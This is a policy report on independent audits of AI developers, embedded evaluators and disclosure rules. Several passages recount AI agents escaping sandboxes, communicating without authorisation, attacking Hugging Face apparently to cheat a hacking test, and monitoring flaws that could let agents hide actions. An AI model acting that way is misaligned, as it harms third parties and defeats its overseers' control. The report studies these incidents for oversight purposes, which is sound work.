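Outsiders often test models in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a system safely (a regulatory sandbox is a supervised legal scheme for trials). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 during hacking tests with the testing company Irregular. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google's model did the same. Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. In the cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access.

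Anthropic's models were running without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, which the company says would have blocked what the models did. Auditors need unfiltered versions like these to measure a filter, so a sandbox has to contain behaviour that the missing safeguards would normally stop. Someone also has to check that the sandbox contains it. One of Anthropic's cases happened in January, but nobody found it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have exposed the problem sooner.

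Correct settings may not be enough to contain the most capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Testers sometimes have good reasons to allow internet access. OpenAI says the UK institute deliberately left it on in some hacking tests so the models could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. A sandbox for such tests needs a list of permitted destinations and a person who can stop the run.

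## What have independent assessments of AI developers achieved so far?

Outside assessors have found faults in developers' tests and safeguards, and developers say they have fixed some of these faults. Assessors are also gaining more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six of them roughly the same access as its own risk staff, and in November OpenAI agreed to admit four organisations on narrower terms. But the assessors with the deepest access mostly study harm that AI systems do unprompted, such as breaking out of a sandbox. Their work reveals much less about whether a person can get harmful output from a public product.

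### What a full audit would examine

The proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 is a useful yardstick for judging these assessments. They want auditors to check a developer's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, including weapons development and sexual images of people who have not consented;
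- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files;
- poor information security, which could let a thief copy a model's weights;
- harm that develops as people use AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can still mislead. Even if the filters on a developer's main chatbot work well, the developer might run an internal version with fewer safeguards, supply one customer with a custom version, or store the weights so carelessly that a thief could run the model without filters. Auditors would therefore also look at how staff make safety decisions and how the company uses its computing hardware, which could reveal an undisclosed model.

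Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors still have to trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
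| Moderate (AAL-2) | Several months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety cases, records of decisions, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| High (AAL-3) | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
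| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several separate audit teams | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

After three weeks of testing, an auditor offering limited assurance might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would probably miss undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment, and differences between the company's documented practices and what its staff do. An auditor offering moderate assurance could also report, for example, that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. It would also check that the model it tested is the one the public uses.

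As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing practice reached limited assurance. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI among the first audits at that level. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Brundage and colleagues recommended limited assurance as the minimum for leading AI systems in general, and moderate assurance soon for the most advanced developers. They expected moderate assurance to be feasible by mid-2026 if people invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets.

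### Lessons from accountants and aircraft makers

Accountants have long examined confidential records and published conclusions that investors rely on, so secrecy alone does not make audits impossible. But auditors have also failed badly, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. After Enron and other scandals, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

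The proposed rules on independence also come largely from accounting. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and an auditing firm should not depend on one client for much of its income. Other fields set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Payment should never depend on the findings, auditing should stay separate from consulting, and people who move between a developer and an auditor should wait before working on that developer's audits.

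These rules are hard to apply in a field with few clients and few experts. An auditor that serves a handful of leading developers could easily exceed a 15% income limit, and many of the experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues therefore accept that a higher limit may be necessary, and would let shareholders do supporting work if they disclose their holdings. They also want progress by the end of 2026 towards a payment system that does not make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit.

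The Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which have been blamed partly on regulators' deference to a manufacturer under commercial pressure, are a warning about self-certification. Security testing is a more encouraging example, because testers can attack a company's systems and still work with it to repair them, as the UK AI Security Institute did with OpenAI in 2025.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, helped write the proposal, and all three organisations could benefit from greater demand for audits. But the rules would also restrict them, and much of the proposal follows established practice in other industries.

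### What outsiders could do with documents and test versions

Even a reviewer with limited access can improve a developer's evidence. METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to study the biology and hacking risks of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. One of the biology tests had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected version. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training material, which brought the material closer to the test. METR had asked for graphs of how the biology and hacking results changed when the model used more computing power to answer, but OpenAI supplied them for only one test.

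OpenAI gave METR (2026) the finished GPT-5.6 Sol model, along with a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model generates while working on a problem. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about its practices. This is roughly the access that Brundage and colleagues describe for limited assurance.

METR has also examined models that the public cannot use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. That is a broader question than whether one product is ready for release, but METR had only four weeks to assess all four companies.

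Reviewing a developer's own report is quicker still. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Reviewers can find weak reasoning this way, but they can't discover incidents the company left out.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks, which arise while a developer is using the model internally, long before release. Risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs, which a tester cannot see in the model's answers. Apollo says that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.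 Apollo has been preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident's timing supports it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026, then found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face for several days. Hundreds of them eventually took part, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. OpenAI then let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate.

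The researchers initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Six days is short even by the standard for limited assurance, although the researchers may have continued their analysis elsewhere.

There was far too much material for three people to read. They wrote that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, and warned that these agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that the agents' reports often left out key details, contained mistakes, sounded too confident or were very hard to understand.

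If an analysis agent reports that one of OpenAI's agents sent a certain message, a researcher can open the log and check. Checking a report that thousands of other logs contain nothing important would require reading them all. The investigation is therefore good evidence of the main events, including the escape, the unauthorised communication and the joint attack, but weak evidence that nothing else important happened.

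The agents' aims are also uncertain. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test. But Greenblatt said there are no good methods yet for understanding what many AI agents working together are doing and why.

METR now proposes that outsiders investigate incidents more fully by reading the agents' logs, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. According to Tom's Guide, METR is also investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

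### Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood Research did a separate pilot review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building.

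METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another might have let agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, get around security limits. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

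This pilot is probably the clearest success of embedded assessment so far. In only three weeks, two people found serious faults in a system that an outsider with an ordinary account cannot reach. However, they examined the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their findings don't show how well the current system works.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

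On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one stage of its training.

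| Assessor | Question | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, researchers | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons |
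| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward)? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at training and test tasks, and monitoring records from that run | One training run only |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own tests for such misbehaviour good enough, and what do they miss? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, researchers | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved; no public results on internal-only models |
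| Goodfire | What can a model's internal activity reveal about faults that arise in training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to hold a second in early 2027, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, this time of its monitoring, but the scope is undecided.

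According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors receive some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms that thezvi quotes for Apollo, METR and Transluce do not mention source code, so it is unclear which assessors will get it.

Apollo's assessment has the most clearly stated claims. It will examine whether:

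- training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

This follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which asks evaluators to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. It partly answers an objection Cotra raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

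Apollo at least has explicit claims to test, but some of them are much easier to disprove than to confirm. A single log of a model sabotaging its developer's work would refute the claim that models have never attempted it. Apollo could not confirm that claim even by reading thousands of logs that show no sabotage, especially if OpenAI can withhold others.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The agreements give assessors less access than employees have. Thezvi points out that the agreements cover short pilots, that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom assessors can talk to. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety procedures and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

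METR had asked for more in October, writing that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. It had also proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. However, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run, so its assessment may be thorough despite its narrow scope.

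Some of the harshest criticism comes from three former OpenAI safety researchers who, according to thezvi, were closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. They see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment. The three are in dispute with OpenAI, which, thezvi reports, had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration.

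OpenAI anticipated some of these complaints in its announcement. The company says it developed the arrangements with the assessors' advice, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It notes that the field has no standard rules for such work yet. It calls the agreements a first phase and expects more embedded assessments. It also says that some investigations need long periods on site, while others need only a released model or public documents.

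These are good reasons for giving four assessors different terms, but they do not explain why OpenAI should choose which employees Apollo can question. An assessor checking whether staff follow the written rules needs to hear from people the company would not have picked.

Goodfire's role also differs from the others'. It will help OpenAI monitor training and correct faults, which thezvi thinks looks much like contract work. Thezvi also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but under the rules Brundage and colleagues propose, it would count as consulting rather than auditing.

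### Anthropic's outside evaluators

Anthropic has come closer to the September promise. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, the company says it has started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings.

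Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models from the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its designs because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share a design detail, after internal approval, when the assessment needs it. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

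On paper, this access resembles that for moderate assurance, and in some respects exceeds it. But METR lacks the authority to examine whatever it chooses, which high assurance would require, and has no legal right to be there. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic selects its own evaluators, while a bank cannot choose its examiner or send one away.

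Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It is developing three tiers, with METR at the top. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the bottom tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access afterwards.

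Anthropic's largest financial commitment is to Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. They were still working out many details when they announced the partnership in September.

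Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The open letter that Geoffrey Hinton backed in September says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition.

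Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's payments may not make it dependent. The joint business is the more serious problem, because Accenture presumably earns money when clients adopt Anthropic's models, and a damaging report by Faculty could hurt those sales. Faculty could still find real faults, but outsiders would have reason to discount a favourable report.

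### Harmful output or a model's own conduct?

Most of the assessments with inside access concern what models do unprompted. These include the Hugging Face investigation, the review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR's four-company pilot and the four agreements of November. Apollo Research has also tested finished models for this kind of behaviour. Its *Scheming research* lists deception, covert pursuit of unintended goals and sabotage as the subjects of its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

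The emphasis is understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations. But even if Apollo confirmed all four of OpenAI's claims, a user might still be able to get weapons instructions out of ChatGPT. The two subjects overlap only partly. For example, monitoring that catches an agent attacking a website on its own initiative may also catch one whose user told it to attack.

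Fewer assessments deal with harmful output. METR's review of the gpt-oss study was about how much a modified model could help with biological or computer attacks. SecureBio is examining Anthropic's reasoning about weapons, and Faculty's planned work includes testing safeguards. The 2025 government tests, described in the previous section, are probably still the most thorough outside examination of either company's safeguards against harmful output.

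None of these assessments has sexual deepfakes as its stated subject, although such deepfakes caused the best-documented failure in this field. xAI did not take part in METR's pilot. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers from outside, gave xAI a failing grade in July. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of OpenAI's varied work with external testers. xAI and X promised the Canadian privacy regulator a yearly audit, which would be more relevant to harmful output than anything the embedded assessors have taken on so far.

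### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Independent assessments depend on a few small organisations, above all METR. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022 as part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. METR now has six people inside Anthropic, has agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run, and is investigating Anthropic's sandbox incidents. Business Standard reports that Barnes has said METR is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

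The demand for outside investigations could far exceed the supply. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, describes the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. If outsiders spent six days on site for each, they would need 480 days, or about two working years. Many of the others were probably smaller, but six days was not enough to read the material from the one they investigated.

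METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Experts with no such ties would be hard to find in a field this small. Even without taking the companies' money, METR still needs their permission for access. Outside evaluators told NPR that the balance of power is lopsided and that no uniform rules protect them.

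Larger firms could supply more staff, but they are more likely to do other business with the developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. More staff would not solve the scientific problems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers do not know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex.

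Anthropic agrees that it should not pay evaluators indefinitely and says the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments. Such a fund could support METR's work as well as Accenture's, and would give evaluators one less reason to please the developers they assess. Unless the rules on access changed too, evaluators would still have to stay on good terms with developers, who decide whether to give them access.

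## How much should developers disclose, and to whom?

Most developers could publish far more than they do about how they test their safeguards and how often those safeguards fail, without helping rivals or attackers much. They have good reasons to keep model weights and working bypasses from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep them from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

### Four audiences

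Anything a developer publishes reaches customers, journalists, rivals and criminals at the same time. Vetted researchers have had their identity and purpose checked, and they usually choose their own questions and expect to publish the answers. Contracted auditors work under an agreement that defines their access and what stays confidential. Regulators can often demand records by law, and their staff usually have a legal duty to protect those records.

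For Grok's image tool, the public would need to know how many sexualised images of real people get past the filter and how xAI counts them. A researcher studying which people the filter protects least would need a sample of requests without users' names. An auditor would need access to the filter, and a regulator might need the internal messages that show when staff learned of the problem. Only the count and the counting method would have to be public, but xAI and X have agreed to send their reports to the Canadian regulator, not the public.

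People who seem to disagree about disclosure may have different audiences in mind. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to read confidential records and do not think publication could replace that. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues that everyone should have the models themselves. A company could accept the first proposal and reject the second without contradicting itself.

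### What companies publish now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, from training data to risk mitigation and economic impact. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. The average was 37 in 2023, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), so the drop erased most of the gain made in 2024.

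The 13 companies' scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Without IBM, the average would be about 35. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters, around 75, 35 and 15. Exame places Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle of the ranking.

Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index in 2025, when the researchers added indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes the new criteria but also reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Adding companies cannot explain Meta's fall, though harder questions might explain some of it. The index itself also helped raise the earlier figure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) says that companies prepared reports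 for that edition and revealed new information on an average of 16 indicators each.

Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing and what happens after release. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, but none for its main public datasets, which OpenAI does not name. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, xAI earns one point on the first 26 indicators, for revealing that it owns the computers it trains on. Most developers also release models without the training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises a separate Stanford report.

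Customers may influence what companies disclose, since a business such as a bank can ask difficult questions before it signs a contract, which a person who downloads a chatbot can't do. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for information about how they build their models.

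The index measures openness to the public, so a high score does not show that a product is safe. On the energy indicator, for example, a developer can earn the point by explaining what it could not measure and why. Openness is only a starting point for checking whether safeguards work.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to people familiar with the discussions who spoke to Reuters in October 2026. The fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns why an expensive training method failed could save a competitor months without copying any files.

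The information needed to judge a risk can also be a valuable secret. For example, the way a developer rewards a model during training may explain why the model cheats on tests, but it may also give the company its lead. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

The best reply is that developers can show secrets to an auditor without making them public, as companies do in accounting. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Staff may speak less freely with a colleague in the room, and the second measure would further limit a small supply of evaluators. METR, which works with both companies, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026).

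Companies also sometimes use the trade-secret argument to withhold information it doesn't cover. For example, a rival can't rebuild a filter from knowing that it misses 3% of harmful requests. The rival could embarrass the company by advertising the figure, but trade-secret protection isn't meant to prevent embarrassment.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

Details of a safeguard could show attackers its weak points. Security engineers' standard answer is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system, as long as the key stayed secret. Designers of modern encryption publish their methods, and other cryptographers spend years attacking them before banks and phone makers adopt the ones that survive.

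This works because only the key has to stay secret, and the key is a random number that the user can replace. Someone who knows everything about a good cipher except its 128-bit key still faces 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

A trained filter has no such key. Its weights determine which requests it blocks, so a developer who published them would have nothing left to keep secret, and an attacker could practise on a copy. Suppose that one disguised wording in 100,000 gets past the filter and that the developer closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. An attacker using the live product would need about 5,000 accounts on average. An attacker with a copy of the filter could test wordings privately, and the developer would see only the one that worked.

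Keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence, because some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones. Much of what a developer knows about its filter is not very sensitive. Anthropic has published its method for building filters, yet paid testers still needed a great deal of time to find one serious flaw in its latest design.

Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a poor reason to publish a filter's weights, but a good rule for testing filters. Kerckhoffs advised armies not to depend on keeping a cipher's design secret, but he did not ask them to publish it. A developer can follow the same rule by giving trusted testers the filter's design and scores, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with government testers in 2025, and then reporting how long the filter withstood their attacks. If a filter works only because nobody knows how it was built, one departing employee could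 end the protection by revealing the design. Retraining the filter is the nearest equivalent to changing a key, but it is slower, and the new filter may share the old one's weaknesses.

Working bypasses need different treatment because they are dangerous mainly until the developer fixes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is sensible as long as the delay is limited. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw and then publish whether or not it has done so, which keeps the company from suppressing the report.

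### Stolen weights, cost and false comfort

Giving more people access to a model's weights gives thieves more people to bribe, blackmail or trick. Howard, who favours openness, takes this danger seriously. He notes that weights are only numbers, which anyone who obtains them can copy and share for free. But auditors with hosted access never receive a copy, and a team of six adds little to the risk at a company with thousands of employees. The danger of theft also does not justify withholding a test report.

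Cost is a weak reason for a leading developer to refuse an audit. CNBC reports that leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars, so a $1 million audit would use at most a ten-thousandth of that. The same cost could matter to a small company, which is one reason to reserve demanding audits for the most capable systems.

Delay matters more, because a developer that waits a few weeks can lose its lead over a rival. But much of what auditors examine, such as how staff handle warnings and whether the logs are complete, does not depend on the final model. Auditors can do that work during development and leave a shorter test for the end. Some delay would remain, but companies would accept it more easily if their rivals faced the same rule.

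A weak audit can also do harm by making people trust a product that nobody has examined properly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what assessors examine.

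These critics want stronger audits, not more secrecy. Until stronger audits exist, auditors can limit false reassurance by stating exactly what they examined. "We found no sabotage" would mislead readers if the auditors had spent six weeks on three models and the company had chosen which logs they saw. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This will help people who read the report, but many will see only a headline.

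For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, these arguments support something like the following division.

| Material | Public | Vetted researchers | Contracted auditors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates, wrongful blocks and test methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working bypasses | In outline, after repair | In detail, after repair | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous test requests | Number and type | A sample | Yes | On demand |
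| Weights of the model and its filters | No | Remote use for agreed projects | Remote use | Remote use, with expert help |
| Training methods | In outline | In outline | As far as the question requires | On demand |
| Staff messages and records of decisions | No | No | Yes | On demand |

### Should anyone be able to download the model?

Howard would reject the "No" in the table's row on weights. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a model, a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. The only way to prevent misuse of a model would therefore be to restrict people to using it through a controlled service. The few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else, and could widen the gap by using the model to build its successor. Governments and criminals would also have a strong incentive to steal the model.

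He would rather release the models and regulate what people do with them. He says that most people are not criminals, and that a large and varied group of experts with full access would find and counter more threats than a handful of company employees. He cites cybersecurity as a field where broad participation has improved safety.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, makes a more practical case in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone with no signal. The broadcaster and the farmers own their models and needed no company's permission to build or run them.

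Özcan and colleagues object that releasing weights has "no undo button", and that people can remove a model's safeguards at little cost. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety because the models keep improving. They propose a tiered approach, in which a developer opens a model only with credible evidence that the risks can be controlled.

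Their objection weakens the argument that openness improves safety by letting more people look for flaws. When a volunteer finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers can issue a correction, and users have good reason to install it. But people who want harmful output would ignore a correction to a model's safeguards. Defenders get the same model as attackers, which may be enough in computer security, where they can use it to find and fix flaws first, but it doesn't help a woman whose colleague has used a model to make a fake nude from her photograph.

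Howard's argument about power is harder to answer. The public may learn from an audit whether a company controls its model well, but the company still controls it. Better audits will therefore not satisfy someone who worries mainly about a few companies becoming too powerful. Whether that worry outweighs the risk of misuse depends on how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, and the answer will differ for a cassava app and a model that can help design a pathogen.

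Open-weight releases also tend to leave out information an outside checker would want. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. DeepSeek and Meta both publish weights but scored poorly on the Transparency Index. Özcan and colleagues add that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Releases like these let anyone strip a model's safeguards without showing how the company built them. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland published more, releasing its national model's weights, data and training code.

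### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Evaluators had limited freedom to publish before 2026. In answers reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that anyone who tested a model before release needed permission to publish the results, while outsiders who independently tested a released model could publish without the company's approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models.

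In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

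Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would remove confidential information, as it normally does, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

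These answers narrow the dispute but don't settle it. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's distinction between approving a report and redacting it depends on who decides what is confidential. Reuters saw an existing contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer can call almost anything confidential, it can use that clause as a veto.

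The terms that Apollo Research and Transluce accepted in November deal with part of this problem. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to discuss the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

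The rules are stricter for what employees tell Apollo in conversation, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a weekend, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo could not see the relevant logs. Apollo could not publish the engineer's claim. It could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm information and explain how this limited its conclusions.

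This rule keeps Apollo from publishing office rumours as fact. But it gives OpenAI a say over some of the most damaging evidence, and employees can't easily avoid it by approaching Apollo privately. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally.

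Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the public version cannot include results for models used only inside the company. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Giving an oversight body a fuller version than the public gets is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but this committee belongs to the foundation connected with the company being assessed, which is a weakness. Transluce's announcement does not mention a regulator receiving the full report.

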